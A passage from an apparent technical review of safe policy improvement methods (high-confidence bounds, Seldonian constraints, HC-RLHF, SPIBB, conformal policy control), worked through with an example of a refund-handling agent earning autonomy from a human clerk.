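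To see how often each bound is wrong, Thomas and colleagues drew samples from a gamma distribution with a true average of 100 and a long tail of high values, like that of weighted returns. They repeated this 100,000 times for each sample size between 20 and 2,000. A 95% lower bound should exceed 100 in at most 5% of trials. The bound from the concentration inequality never exceeded 100. The t-test's error rate was below 5% in small samples and approached 5% in large ones. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout, and was slightly above 5% in a longer version of the test in Thomas's dissertation. The concentration inequality avoided errors by leaving a wide margin. With 200 samples, its bound would typically be about 72, compared with 92 for the t-test.

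The t-test was conservative in this comparison because the long tail was on the high side. For an AI agent, the long tail is often on the low side, with many ordinary successes and an occasional disaster. Suppose the agent alone gets one request in 500 wrong, and the agent and clerk together get one in 1,000 wrong. The agent alone has a 45% chance of making no mistakes in 400 audited requests. Every score is then 1, the standard deviation is zero, and both the t-test and the bootstrap put the lower bound at 100%. The agent alone therefore passes 45% of the time despite being worse, although the shop had accepted only a 5% chance of this error. The truncated inequality would put the lower bound at about 97.8%, and the agent would not pass.

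All three bounds also assume that episodes are independent. An agent tends to repeat a mistake on similar cases, which often arrive together, for example when one fraud ring files ten claims. If requests come in groups of ten and scores within a group have a correlation of 0.3, a t-test that treats them as independent has a true error rate of about 20% instead of 5%. Treating each group as one episode would fix this, but would leave fewer episodes.

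The truncated inequality gives a valid bound when the episodes are independent, the logged probabilities are right and conditions stay the same. The t-test and the bootstrap give approximately valid bounds when the data include enough of the rare outcomes that matter. They are unsuitable if a single failure could cause serious harm and the test set contains no such failures.

### The 2015 experiments

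Thomas and colleagues set δ at 0.05 and the floor at the estimated performance of the initial policy. In Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, the algorithm with the concentration inequality never changed the policy when it had 50 trajectories. It found an improvement with 900, or with 400 when it used cross-validation. The version with the t-test needed fewer trajectories, and the version with the bootstrap needed the fewest. With 5,000, all three versions moved directly to an optimal policy.

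A version that runs the algorithm repeatedly as data come in improved the policy with as few as 50 trajectories when it used the bootstrap. It reuses old test data in later tests, so the guarantee doesn't strictly hold after the first policy change. Even so, it wrongly declared a policy safe in fewer than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never on the grid or in the marketing problem.

These error rates are reassuring, but the experiments were not a hard test of the method. The initial policy on the grid was deliberately chosen to leave room for improvement, and when most candidates are better than the floor, the safety test has few chances to pass a bad one. The marketing results also come from only ten trials, and zero errors in ten trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to 26%.

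In the marketing problem, the policy chose which advertisement to show each visitor to a web page. Thomas's dissertation gives figures for a similar problem. Under the current policy, the observed click rate was 0.432%. From 100,000 trajectories, the truncated inequality gave a 95% lower bound of 0.447% for the new policy, whose actual rate was about 0.496%. The test could therefore support an improvement of only about 3%, although the actual improvement was about 15%. The new policy still passed, but one with half the advantage would probably have failed on the same amount of data.

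Importance weighting can fail to detect an improvement when the candidate differs greatly from the policy that produced the data. Radi, Hanna and colleagues (2022) tested this on Mountain Car with more recent learning algorithms in *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning*. The data came from a half-trained policy that acted at random 30% of the time. In each of up to ten rounds, a learner received 20 new trajectories and the safety test received 280. Two of the three learners came to outperform the half-trained policy, but a bootstrap bound based on importance weights never detected the improvement.

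For one learner, two other estimators detected the improvement by the fourth round. One built a model of the environment from the data and ran the candidate policy in it, and the other combined such a model with importance weights. But using a model adds the assumption that its predictions are accurate. If it wrongly predicts how customers react to a new kind of message, the estimate will be wrong however many times the computer resamples the data.

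### When the baseline's value is also an estimate

Cho, Pop and colleagues (2024) point out in *CSPI-MT* that when the floor is the measured performance of the current policy, the 2015 test ignores the error in that measurement. Suppose the refund agent is very slightly worse than the current arrangement, and the shop measures both on separate samples of the same size. If the shop compares the agent's lower bound with the current arrangement's average, the agent passes about 12% of the time instead of 5%. The extra passes come when the current arrangement has had an unlucky run. Taking larger samples of both doesn't help, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the error.

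Later work has the same weakness. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) applies the 2015 test with the bootstrap to a planner for self-driving cars. The planner adopts a new driving policy if the lower bound on that policy's performance is at least the estimated performance of the current one. Hu and colleagues report returns 44.7% higher than those of a standard reinforcement learning planner when another car suddenly cuts in, and 108.2% higher in emergency braking. Those figures measure average performance, not how often the test accepts a worse policy. Hu and colleagues also call the result monotonic improvement, but a test with error probability δ can't guarantee that.

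The remedy is to bound the difference directly, as *Policy Learning with Abstention* does. If all the records come from the baseline, each episode provides an estimate of the difference,

$$D_i=\big(w(\tau_i)-1\big)\,R(\tau_i),$$

and the average of these estimates has the expected value $\rho(\pi_c)-\rho(\pi_b)$. The candidate passes if the lower bound on that average is above zero. This brings the error rate back to δ. The truncated inequality requires values that can't be negative, but since $D_i$ is never below −1 when returns lie between 0 and 1, the user can add 1 to each value and subtract it again at the end.

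Testing the difference can also take less data. When the two policies would choose the same actions with the same probabilities throughout an episode, the weight is 1, $D_i$ is zero and the episode adds no noise. Similarly, if the shop runs both arrangements on the same requests, the difference is zero on every request where their scores match. If each gets 90% right and their scores differ on only 5% of requests, the paired comparison takes a little over a quarter as many requests as a comparison on separate samples.

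### From better returns to any constraint

The same procedure works for requirements other than a higher return. In 2019 Thomas and other researchers set out a general version in the journal *Science*, which they called the Seldonian framework. The user writes a function $g$ that is zero or negative when a result is acceptable and positive when it isn't, and picks δ. The algorithm must then satisfy

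$$\Pr\big(g(\text{alg}(D))\le 0\big)\ge 1-\delta,$$

where alg(D) is whatever the algorithm returns from the data $D$. Safe policy improvement is the special case in which $g$ is the baseline's performance minus the new policy's. If $g$ is the rate of wrongful payouts minus 1%, the same formula expresses an absolute limit. A shop could set several such constraints, for example that the agent must make no more errors than the current arrangement and must not refuse honest customers in one region more often than in another.

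In this framework, the user defines what counts as acceptable, and the algorithm's designer is responsible for meeting that requirement with the stated probability. The framework still has to count "No Solution Found" as acceptable, so it sets $g$ to zero in that case. This is correct by definition when the requirement is a comparison with the baseline, since the baseline is no worse than itself, but it is an assumption when the requirement is an absolute limit. For example, if the current refund desk makes wrongful payouts on 4% of requests and the limit is 1%, a failed test leaves in place a desk that already exceeds the limit.

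### A safety test for language models

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian framework to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model to give answers that people prefer. The paper's version, HC-RLHF, uses people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train a reward model, which scores helpfulness, and a cost model, which scores harmfulness.

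HC-RLHF divides the prompts into a set for training the candidate and a set for the safety test. During training it maximizes helpfulness while keeping a deliberately pessimistic estimate of average harmfulness below a threshold τ, so that the candidate is likely to pass later. The finished model then answers the held-out prompts and the cost model scores the answers. With $m$ answers, average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s_C$, the model passes if

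$$\bar C-\tau+\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m}\,t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\le 0.$$

This is an upper bound because a high harmfulness score is bad. It needs no importance weights because the candidate itself writes the answers. A developer can safely let the candidate write answers during a test because nobody has to act on them. A refund agent's payments are harder to test this way unless the shop can simulate its customers.

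Chittepu and colleagues used HC-RLHF to train three small open models, Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and LLaMa3.2-3B. They compared the results with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that also limits average harmfulness but has no held-out test. GPT-4 judged the LLaMa models' answers to 100 new prompts. It rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, with 15 ties. On harmlessness, HC-RLHF won 46, lost 29 and tied 25, a lead only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

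To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the full procedure 30 times on the smallest model with 1,000 training samples, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test and were safe according to the cost model's scores on a large held-out set. Thirty trials without a failure are just enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 10%. But none of the candidates was unsafe by this measure, so the experiment doesn't show that the test would catch an unsafe model.

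A second experiment made the requirement stricter by lowering τ in steps from 0 to −12. It used the LLaMa model, with 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test. HC-RLHF produced a model that met the requirement at all five thresholds, while Safe RLHF failed to at the two strictest, −9 and −12. We would expect this pattern if the pessimistic training constraint helps, but with only one run at each threshold, it is weak evidence about error rates.

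The guarantee depends on the t-test's normality assumption, and very harmful answers may be too rare to appear in the test set, like the rare refund errors above. Chittepu and colleagues show that Hoeffding's inequality can replace the t-test if the scores are bounded. They also assume that users' prompts stay the same after deployment, and note that people may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection. Even a valid bound would limit only average harmfulness, as scored by the cost model. For example, ninety-nine answers with a score of −10 and one with a score of +500 average about −5, which meets a threshold of zero.

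### Testing many candidates at once

When the data are noisy, an algorithm that uses a fifth of them to choose a single candidate may pick a policy that fails the safety test when a similar one would have passed. Cho and colleagues therefore test several candidates. They study threshold policies, which apply a treatment to everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Many autonomy levels have this form. For example, a shop might want to know whether it can safely let its agent pay refunds of up to $20, $50 or $100 without approval.

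A simple way to test $k$ candidates is the Bonferroni correction, which tests each at δ/k. This is often stricter than necessary because the errors in the candidates' estimates are correlated. The $50 and $60 cutoffs, for example, treat most requests identically, so if chance makes one estimate too high, the other is probably too high as well. CSPI-MT measures these correlations, simulates 10,000 sets of errors that share them, and sets the margin so that all the lower bounds hold together with probability about 1 − δ. It starts with the cutoff most likely to pass and adds cutoffs with higher estimated gains as long as it predicts that all of them will pass. If several pass, it adopts the one with the highest estimated gain.

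Cho and colleagues compared CSPI-MT with the 2015 method on simulated data and on records of 33,797 unemployed people in France who had been assigned to private or public job counselling in an experiment. The simulated policy used age to decide who should get the public programme. At an allowed error rate of 5%, CSPI-MT found an improvement more than twice as often as the 2015 method with the t-test in two simulated problems, and about 50% more often in the French data.

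A version that tests only one cutoff did nearly as well in most cases, so much of the gain comes from a better estimator, which predicts each person's outcome and applies importance weights only to the prediction errors. Testing several cutoffs helped most when the score was only loosely related to who benefited. The 2015 method with a strict guarantee never found an improvement, but Cho and colleagues ran it with Hoeffding's inequality instead of the tighter truncated one, so the result understates what the original could do.

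They also ran a hard check that the 2015 experiments lacked, using a problem in which the baseline was already the best policy, so any change was a mistake. Choosing the cutoff with the highest estimated gain led to a worse policy more than 80% of the time. The error rate of every safety test stayed within the allowed limit, at every limit from 1% to 20%. This is good evidence that the approximate bounds can work on moderately large samples, at least when disasters are not rare.

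Cho, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *SNPL*, drop the split and use all the data both to choose candidates and to test them. Reusing data is dangerous because the choice can depend on accidents in the records, so SNPL limits that dependence. It adds random noise to each candidate's lower bound and to the passing mark, and keeps a small number of candidates whose noisy bounds clear the noisy mark. The noise makes the choice ε-stable, a condition borrowed from research on data privacy. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set $E$ of possible choices,

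$$\Pr(\text{choice from }D\in E)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr(\text{choice from }D'\in E).$$

With Cho and colleagues' settings and 12,000 records, changing one record alters the probability of any choice by less than 0.1%. SNPL then computes new lower bounds for the remaining candidates at a slightly stricter error level, about 0.08 if the user allows 0.1. It can also enforce several constraints at once.

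The main test used a technology company's experiment with text-message notifications. SNPL had to choose among 2,949 policies without reducing user retention or raising messaging costs by more than 50%. With 12,000 records and strict guarantees, it found an acceptable policy in 99.3% of simulated runs, compared with at most 34% for data splitting or the Bonferroni correction, and it made no errors. With approximate bounds and 500 or fewer records, up to 44% of the policies returned by one version of data splitting broke a constraint. That percentage counts only the runs that returned a new policy, so it can exceed the allowed 10% without breaking the guarantee, but it is the relevant error rate for someone who has just adopted one.

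SNPL is designed for noisy data and large sets of candidates. In other settings, the noise it adds can make it find fewer improvements than other methods. In a simulated problem with a clearer signal and 2,500 candidates, it found an improvement in 20% of runs, compared with 54% for the Bonferroni correction and up to 51% for data splitting. A company choosing among a few autonomy levels may not need such an elaborate method. If it fixes five levels in advance, it can test each at 1% to keep the total error at 5%. This makes the t-test's margin about 41% wider, so detecting the same improvement takes roughly twice as much data.

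## Departing from the baseline only where data are plentiful

The safety tests described so far accept or reject a candidate policy as a whole. Suppose the refund agent has a long record on small claims for damaged goods and almost none on lost jewellery. If uncertainty about the jewellery makes the policy fail, the clerk keeps approving the small claims too. The shop could instead let the agent decide the small claims alone and leave the jewellery to the agent and clerk together. Several methods work this way, copying the baseline in every situation-action pair with too few records and looking for improvements only in the rest.

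### Judging both policies in the same model

In *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016) argued for combining policies situation by situation. They start from a model estimated from data. For each situation and action, it contains the estimated probability of each next situation and a limit on how wrong those estimates may be. The many models that fit within these limits form the set Ξ, and $\rho(\pi,\xi)$ is the performance of policy π if model ξ is the true one.

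A common test takes the new policy's performance in the model that is worst for it, and compares that with the baseline's performance in the model that is best for the baseline. When the limits are wide, even the baseline can fail this test against itself. Petrik and colleagues evaluate both policies in the same model and choose

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\big(\rho(\pi,\xi)-\rho(\pi_b,\xi)\big).$$

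They call this minimizing the robust baseline regret. The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true model is in Ξ, that policy is no worse than the baseline.

The best policy may have to be random. Suppose two models fit the data. In one, action A improves on the baseline by 1 and action B by nothing, and in the other the reverse is true. Neither action alone guarantees an improvement, but choosing between them by a coin toss guarantees an expected improvement of 1/2.

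Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. If only the new policy mattered, a computer could work backwards and pick the worst next situations for each situation and action separately. But the same model has to make the new policy do badly and the baseline do well. Where both policies reach the same situation, a change that hurts one may also hurt the other. Which effect is larger depends on how often each policy gets there, which in turn depends on the model's other probabilities.

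The difficulty disappears if we know exactly what happens under the baseline, because its performance is then a constant. Petrik and colleagues' practical algorithm therefore assumes no error in the estimated outcomes of the baseline's own actions. This is reasonable when the baseline always takes the same action in a given situation and has produced plenty of data. But *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) points out that if the baseline takes each available action some of the time, the assumption removes all the uncertainty.

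### Baseline bootstrapping

Laroche and colleagues' own method, known as SPIBB after the title of their paper, is much easier to compute. Despite the name, it has nothing to do with bootstrap resampling. It needs the records and the baseline's action probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Count how often each situation-action pair occurs in the records.
2. List as uncertain every pair that occurs fewer than $N_\wedge$ times.
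3. Estimate from the records what follows each action, and use this to compute the action's value, which is the expected return from taking it and then following the current version of the policy.
4. In each situation, give the uncertain actions the same probabilities as the baseline does. Give all the remaining probability to whichever of the other actions has the highest estimated value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops changing.

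Laroche and colleagues illustrate step 4 with four actions. The table uses their numbers and adds names from the refund desk.

| Action | Estimated value | Enough records? | Baseline | SPIBB | Relaxed variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 1 | No | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Ask for a photograph | 2 | Yes | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Offer a replacement | 3 | Yes | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Pay | 4 | No | 20% | 20% | 20% |

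Paying looks best, but that estimate rests on few records, so the probability of paying stays at 20%. The relaxed variant may lower the probability of an uncertain action but never raise it. It has no safety proof, yet it did better than the original in most of the experiments, probably because actions that a sensible baseline seldom takes tend to be bad. The original did slightly better when the data came from random actions.

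The theorem for the original method says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's performance is at least the baseline's minus ζ, where

$$\zeta=\frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}}\;-\;\hat\Delta.$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible size of the expected return, and $\hat\Delta$ is the improvement that the estimated model predicts. The first term allows for errors in that model. Suppose it is 0.1. If the model predicts an improvement of 0.15, ζ is −0.05, and the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.05. If the model predicts an improvement of only 0.02, ζ is 0.08, and the theorem allows a loss of up to 0.08. The slack ζ therefore depends partly on the result of the calculation, and a user who wants a guaranteed improvement has to check that ζ is negative.

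The bound covers every policy that SPIBB could return, so the same records can be used both to choose the policy and to support its guarantee, without a held-out test set.

### The visits needed for a useful guarantee

One of Laroche and colleagues' main tests was a five-by-five grid with 25 situations, four directions of movement, a discount factor of 0.95 and a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. No return can exceed 1. Set δ at 0.05 and let the first term of ζ, written $\zeta_0$, be 0.1. Solving for the threshold gives

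$$N_\wedge=\frac{32\,V_{\max}^2}{\zeta_0^2\,(1-\gamma)^2}\,\ln\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}=\frac{32}{0.1^2\times 0.05^2}\times 25.62\approx 32.8\text{ million}.$$

With an allowance of 0.1, SPIBB needs 32.8 million visits to a state-action pair before it may change anything there. If the baseline takes an action 1% of the time, the situation would have to come up about 3.3 billion times. The allowance isn't strict, since it is half the gap between the baseline's score on this grid, 0.4, and the best policy's, 0.6.

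In the experiments, the thresholds were mostly between 5 and 20. At a threshold of 10, the first term is about 181. Even a policy that never reached the corner would lose only 0.4, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing the term to 0.4 would take about 2 million visits per pair, and the guarantee would still rule nothing out.

The number is so large because the proof covers the worst case everywhere at once. The $2^{|S|}$ accounts for every way of spreading probability over the next situations. The factor 1/(1 − γ), which is 20 here, allows for the largest error recurring at every step in the most harmful direction, and squaring it multiplies the required visits by 400. Laroche and colleagues suspect that a factor of 2 in the proof is unnecessary, and removing it would reduce the requirement to 8.2 million. A whole-policy test of the refund agent's own decisions needed only hundreds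 or thousands of audited requests, because it has to bound the error in one average rather than in a complete model of what every action leads to.

The method still did well in simulations. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 datasets and measured average performance in the worst 1% of runs. By this measure, SPIBB matched or beat the baseline on the grid, except that it sometimes fell slightly short at low thresholds with only ten trajectories. Ordinary learning from the estimated model improved average performance across all runs but sometimes produced terrible policies, even from large datasets, because it relied on estimates for actions that the baseline had taken only once or twice. Thomas and colleagues' method was nearly safe but more cautious than SPIBB on small datasets, even at its best setting, an error allowance of 0.9.

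At practical thresholds, the evidence for SPIBB comes from simulations. They support the idea that leaving rarely tried actions alone prevents the worst mistakes on small, well-defined tasks, but they don't give a company an error probability it can rely on.

### Soft limits

A threshold of 10 treats a pair with nine visits like a pair with none. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced the yes-or-no rule with a budget for each situation:

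$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_b(a\mid s)\big|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ measures uncertainty and shrinks with the square root of the count. The policy can change a lot where it has many records and a little where it has few.

Nadjahi and colleagues described the method as provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof relies on a false assumption. The assumption is that uncertainty grows, on average, by less than a factor of 1/γ from one step to the next. Suppose a situation has one action, which leads to n other situations with equal probability. If the records contain N visits to the first situation, they contain about N/n visits to each of the others, so the uncertainty there is √n times as large. When γ is above about 0.71, the assumption fails even for n = 2.

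Scholl and colleagues repaired the method by also requiring that, in every situation, the new policy's choices have at least as high an average value as the baseline's, judged by the returns recorded under the baseline. If the recorded returns for each pair are independent, the loss is then at most $\varepsilon G/(1-\gamma)$ with probability at least 1 − δ, where $G$ is the largest possible size of a return. For the 25-situation grid, limiting the loss to 0.1 means setting ε at 0.005. Moving ten percentage points of probability from one action to another then takes about 26,500 visits to each, and moving all the probability takes about 2.65 million.

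They tested the bounds on Wet Chicken, a simulated boat trip on a 25-square river where the reward rises as the boat nears a waterfall. The baseline scored 29.5 and the best possible policy 43.1. They calculated that the original SPIBB would need 1,832,114 visits per state-action pair to keep the guaranteed loss within 8 points, so they left it out of the test. (That figure uses δ = 0.95. At the intended 0.05, the formula gives about 2.07 million.) With a million recorded steps, the worst 1% of the repaired method's runs averaged 32.1, or 35.4 with an inequality that uses the variance of the returns, compared with a guarantee of 21.5.

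A third method, DUIPI, subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each action's value. It reached 38.0 with a guarantee of 37.6, but the guarantee assumes that the value estimates are normally distributed, and the method ignores correlations between them. With 50,000 steps or fewer, DUIPI only reproduced the baseline without the baseline's random moves.

### An unknown baseline

Like importance weighting, SPIBB needs the baseline's action probabilities, which a clerk can't supply. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate them from the records. If the desk paid in 30 of the 100 recorded cases of a situation, the estimated probability of paying there is 30%. With $N$ trajectories and an extra error probability of 2δ′, this adds to the slack

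$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3\,|S|\,|A|+4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. On the 25-situation grid with δ′ = 0.05, keeping this addition at 0.1 takes about 25 million trajectories. In their experiments, though, the estimated baseline did almost as well as the true one. The copy will be worst in rare situations, and those are the ones in which SPIBB relies on it.

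### Getting more from the same data

Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, obtained a better bound without changing the algorithm. An action with many possible results is equivalent to a chain of yes-or-no steps: the first result or another, then the second or another, and so on. Estimating a yes-or-no probability is easier than estimating a whole distribution, so the $2^{|S|}$ disappears from the formula. Wienhöft and colleagues give two versions, the second of which uses the beta distribution to bound each yes-or-no probability more tightly. With the same settings as before, the visits needed per pair are:

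| Bound | 25 situations | 100 situations |
|---|---|---|
| Original SPIBB | 32.8 million | 101 million |
| Yes-or-no steps | 18.3 million | 21.8 million |
| Yes-or-no steps with the beta distribution | 13.3 million | about 17 million |

Wienhöft and colleagues call such numbers infeasible in practice. For their experiments, they picked a practical threshold, computed the slack it implied under the old formula, and found the lower threshold that gives the same slack under the new formulas. On the grid, the beta version began to improve on the baseline with about half the data. This gain comes from lowering a threshold that was already far too low for a useful guarantee.

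Knowing something about the task allows larger reductions in the data needed. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* pools the counts of pairs that are known to share the same probabilities. On a slippery grid, for example, the chance of slipping may be the same on every square, so a slip anywhere is evidence about all of them. The method also removes an action before using any data if that action's best possible outcome is worse than what the agent can be sure of getting otherwise. Pooling reduced the data needed by more than two orders of magnitude on the grid and in a 20-round game of rock-paper-scissors, and removing actions gave a similar reduction in two other benchmarks.

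The guarantees were still very loose. With a threshold of 200, they allowed a loss of about 41 points in rock-paper-scissors and 2,895 in a simulated taxi task. Some runs also did worse than the baseline, and pooling made these losses larger because one wrong estimate then affects many pairs. Raising the threshold to 1,000 reduced the problem in rock-paper-scissors.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* adds information from the user, who lists the unsafe situations, the goals and the possible moves. The method computes an interval for the probability of each move and blocks an action if, in the worst case within those intervals, the risk of failing to reach a goal safely is too high. The risk limit was 20% in three benchmarks and 1% in the fourth, a Pacman maze with about 118,000 situations. The thresholds for SPIBB were between 3 and 7 visits.

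Across 1,000 runs per setting, shielding helped most when data were scarce. In the maze, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run at every dataset size. On Frozen Lake, a 64-square grid with holes in the ice, shielded policies trained on little data avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal.

The counts can't explain all of this early advantage. After three visits to a pair on Frozen Lake, the interval formula gives a margin of about 1.3 on either side of the estimated probability, which rules out no value between 0 and 1. Narrowing the margin to 0.1 takes about 480 visits. The early benefit must therefore come largely from the list of hazards and the map of possible moves. A refund desk can list some hazards, such as paying twice for the same order, but probably not all of them. The shield also removes the actions it blocks from the baseline, so the improvement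 guarantee compares the new policy with the shielded baseline, not with the arrangement now in use.

### When no situation recurs

All these methods count how often the same situation comes up. For a language-model agent, the situation includes the customer's message, the earlier exchange and the order record, and two requests almost never match word for word. Nearly every count is therefore one, so with any threshold above one, SPIBB copies the baseline almost everywhere.

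Laroche and colleagues faced a similar problem with a simulated helicopter, whose position and speed vary continuously. They replaced counts with pseudo-counts, in which each past record of the same action contributes max(0, 1 − d), where d is its distance from the present situation. With thresholds of 8 or more, a neural-network version of SPIBB beat the baseline even in the worst 10% of its runs, while the same network without a threshold did worse than the baseline on average. They chose a task in which straight-line distance makes sense, because helicopters with nearly the same position and speed respond alike. Distance between texts is less dependable. "My parcel never arrived" and "My replacement parcel never arrived" differ by one word, but the second may come from someone the shop has already compensated.

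Counts for such an agent therefore depend on how the shop groups its requests, and the shop can get almost any count by changing the grouping. Suppose it has 10,000 audited requests. As a single group, they pass a threshold of 1,000. If the shop divides them by five types of claim, four price bands, five kinds of customer history and ten countries, there are 1,000 groups with an average of ten requests each, before any division by action.

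A coarse grouping can also hide why an action worked. Suppose the shop puts all claims for damaged goods in one group, and 60% of them come from long-standing customers. The clerk pays those claims at once and asks new customers for a photograph. Paying at once is right 99% of the time, and asking first 95%. Both actions have thousands of records, so SPIBB moves all the probability to paying at once and predicts 99% correct outcomes. If paying new customers at once is right only 70% of the time, the share of correct outcomes falls from 97.4% to 87.4%. More data of the same kind would only make the shop more certain of the 99%. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that an action has the same probability of each result for every claim in the group.

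In other cases the estimate is right today but averages over a small part of the group that may grow, which would make the estimate wrong. Suppose 2% of claims in a group are fraudulent. The agent alone gets 99% of the honest claims right and 10% of the fraudulent ones, while the agent and clerk together get 96% and 80%. Overall, the agent alone is more accurate, at 97.2% compared with 95.7%. Once fraud exceeds about 4% of claims, the agent alone is less accurate, and news that the shop has stopped checking could attract the extra fraud.

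Finer groups expose such differences but leave fewer records in each. At a minimum, the groups should separate cases the clerk treats differently. It is sensible to use the counts to identify where the agent might act alone, then test the whole policy, with agent and clerk combined, on fresh requests. In the example with new customers, auditors would find about 87% of outcomes right and the policy would fail, however the shop had grouped the claims. The test would not protect against a later rise in fraud.

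### Granting autonomy skill by skill

Current proposals that promote an agent one skill at a time, such as *The Digital Apprentice*, already group situations this way. SPIBB gives a reason to do so, since the agent can act alone on skills with ample evidence while people keep approving the rest. Every warning about groups applies to skills too. For example, "handling refunds" may be too broad a skill if the evidence comes mostly from cheap items.

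Skills also affect one another. Suppose the shop lets the agent write first replies without review, and its replies encourage more customers to claim refunds. Even if the replies are excellent, the people approving refunds may face more doubtful claims. In principle, SPIBB accounts for this because it values an action by everything that follows, while a scheme that scores each skill separately would miss it.

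Copying the baseline can also block a permission indefinitely. If the current arrangement never takes an action, the action has no records and a baseline probability of zero, so SPIBB never takes it either. A shop that has never closed a customer's account without a second signature can't learn from ordinary refund records whether the agent could do so safely, so it would have to run a separate trial.

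## Capping how far a new policy may depart from a safe one

SPIBB counts how often each situation recurs, so it is hard to use for an agent that seldom sees the same request twice. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster and colleagues instead limit how much more likely each action may be under the new policy than under a safe one. They set this limit from the safe policy's records. The method needs both policies' action probabilities, but situations don't have to recur.

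### The cap and the rescaling

Let $\pi_b$ be the safe policy, $\pi_c$ the new one and β the cap. The policy that goes into use is

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid s)=\frac{\min\{\pi_c(a\mid s),\ \beta\,\pi_b(a\mid s)\}}{\psi},$$

where ψ is the sum of the numerators over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose that for one kind of refund request the safe policy asks for a photograph 90% of the time and pays at once 10% of the time. The new policy, trained to please customers, does the reverse. With β = 3, the cap on paying is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, which replaces the new policy's 0.9. The cap on asking is 2.7 and has no effect, so asking stays at 0.1. Dividing each number by their sum, 0.4, gives a 25% chance of asking and a 75% chance of paying.

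Paying is now 7.5 times as likely as under the safe policy, not 3 times, because the cap applies before rescaling. After rescaling, the limit on the increase is β/ψ, which here is 3/0.4. Even with β = 1, paying becomes five times as likely. To get the safe policy back, the shop would have to lower β to 1/9, the smallest ratio of new to old probability for any action.

The method draws actions from the capped policy by rejection sampling. The new policy drafts an action, and the system accepts the draft with probability $\min\{1,\beta\pi_b/\pi_c\}$ or otherwise draws another. In the example, it accepts every draft that asks for a photograph and a third of those that pay, so each decision takes 2.5 drafts on average. The system never has to compute ψ, which for a language model would require adding up the probabilities of all possible answers.

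### Raising the cap until the risk estimate is too high

The user declares a risk tolerance α, such as wrongful payouts on at most 5% of requests. The method then estimates the risk of each capped policy from the safe policy's records, using importance weights:

$$\hat R(\beta)=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}.$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on request $i$, $w_i$ is its importance weight for the capped policy, and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The terms with $w_{\max}$ account for the next, unseen request by giving it the largest possible loss and weight.

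Suppose the shop has audited 1,000 such requests. Under the safe policy, the agent asked for a photograph in 900 of them, and 18 of those ended in a wrongful payout. It paid at once in the other 100, and 5 of those payouts were wrongful.

| β | Asks for a photograph | Pays at once | Increase in paying | Padded risk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 90% | 10% | none | 2.40% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 5 times | 3.98% |
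| 2 | 33% | 67% | 6.7 times | 4.64% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 7.5 times | 4.96% |
| 4 | 20% | 80% | 8 times | 5.16% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 9 times | 5.55% |

The search starts with the most cautious β and stops at the first one whose estimated risk exceeds α. With these candidate values, it stops at β = 4 and keeps β = 3. Risk does not have to rise steadily with β, so the search may miss a bolder policy that would also pass.

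Without the padding, the estimate for the uncapped new policy would be 4.7%, and the shop would adopt it. With 10,000 records and the same error rates, the padded estimate would be 4.79%, and the shop could drop the cap.

The padding also makes the method poorly suited to a strict comparison with the baseline. The safe policy's observed risk is 2.30%, but its padded estimate is 2.40%. If the shop set α at 2.3%, the search would fail at its first step and keep the safe policy, however good the new one was. To adopt anything else, the user has to tolerate slightly more risk than was observed under the safe policy.

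With the cap, an agent can still make some use of a new policy that High Confidence Policy Improvement would reject outright, and the user can change α later without retraining anything. But like SPIBB, the cap can't introduce an action that the safe policy never takes, since β times a probability of zero is still zero.

### The theorem and its stability term

The theorem assumes that the safe policy's true risk is at most α, that losses lie between 0 and $B$, and that all the policies give some probability to the same actions. It also assumes that the safe policy passes the padded check. Then the expected loss on the next action satisfies

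$$\mathbb{E}[L]\le\alpha+\max(\alpha,\,B-\alpha)\,\varepsilon,$$

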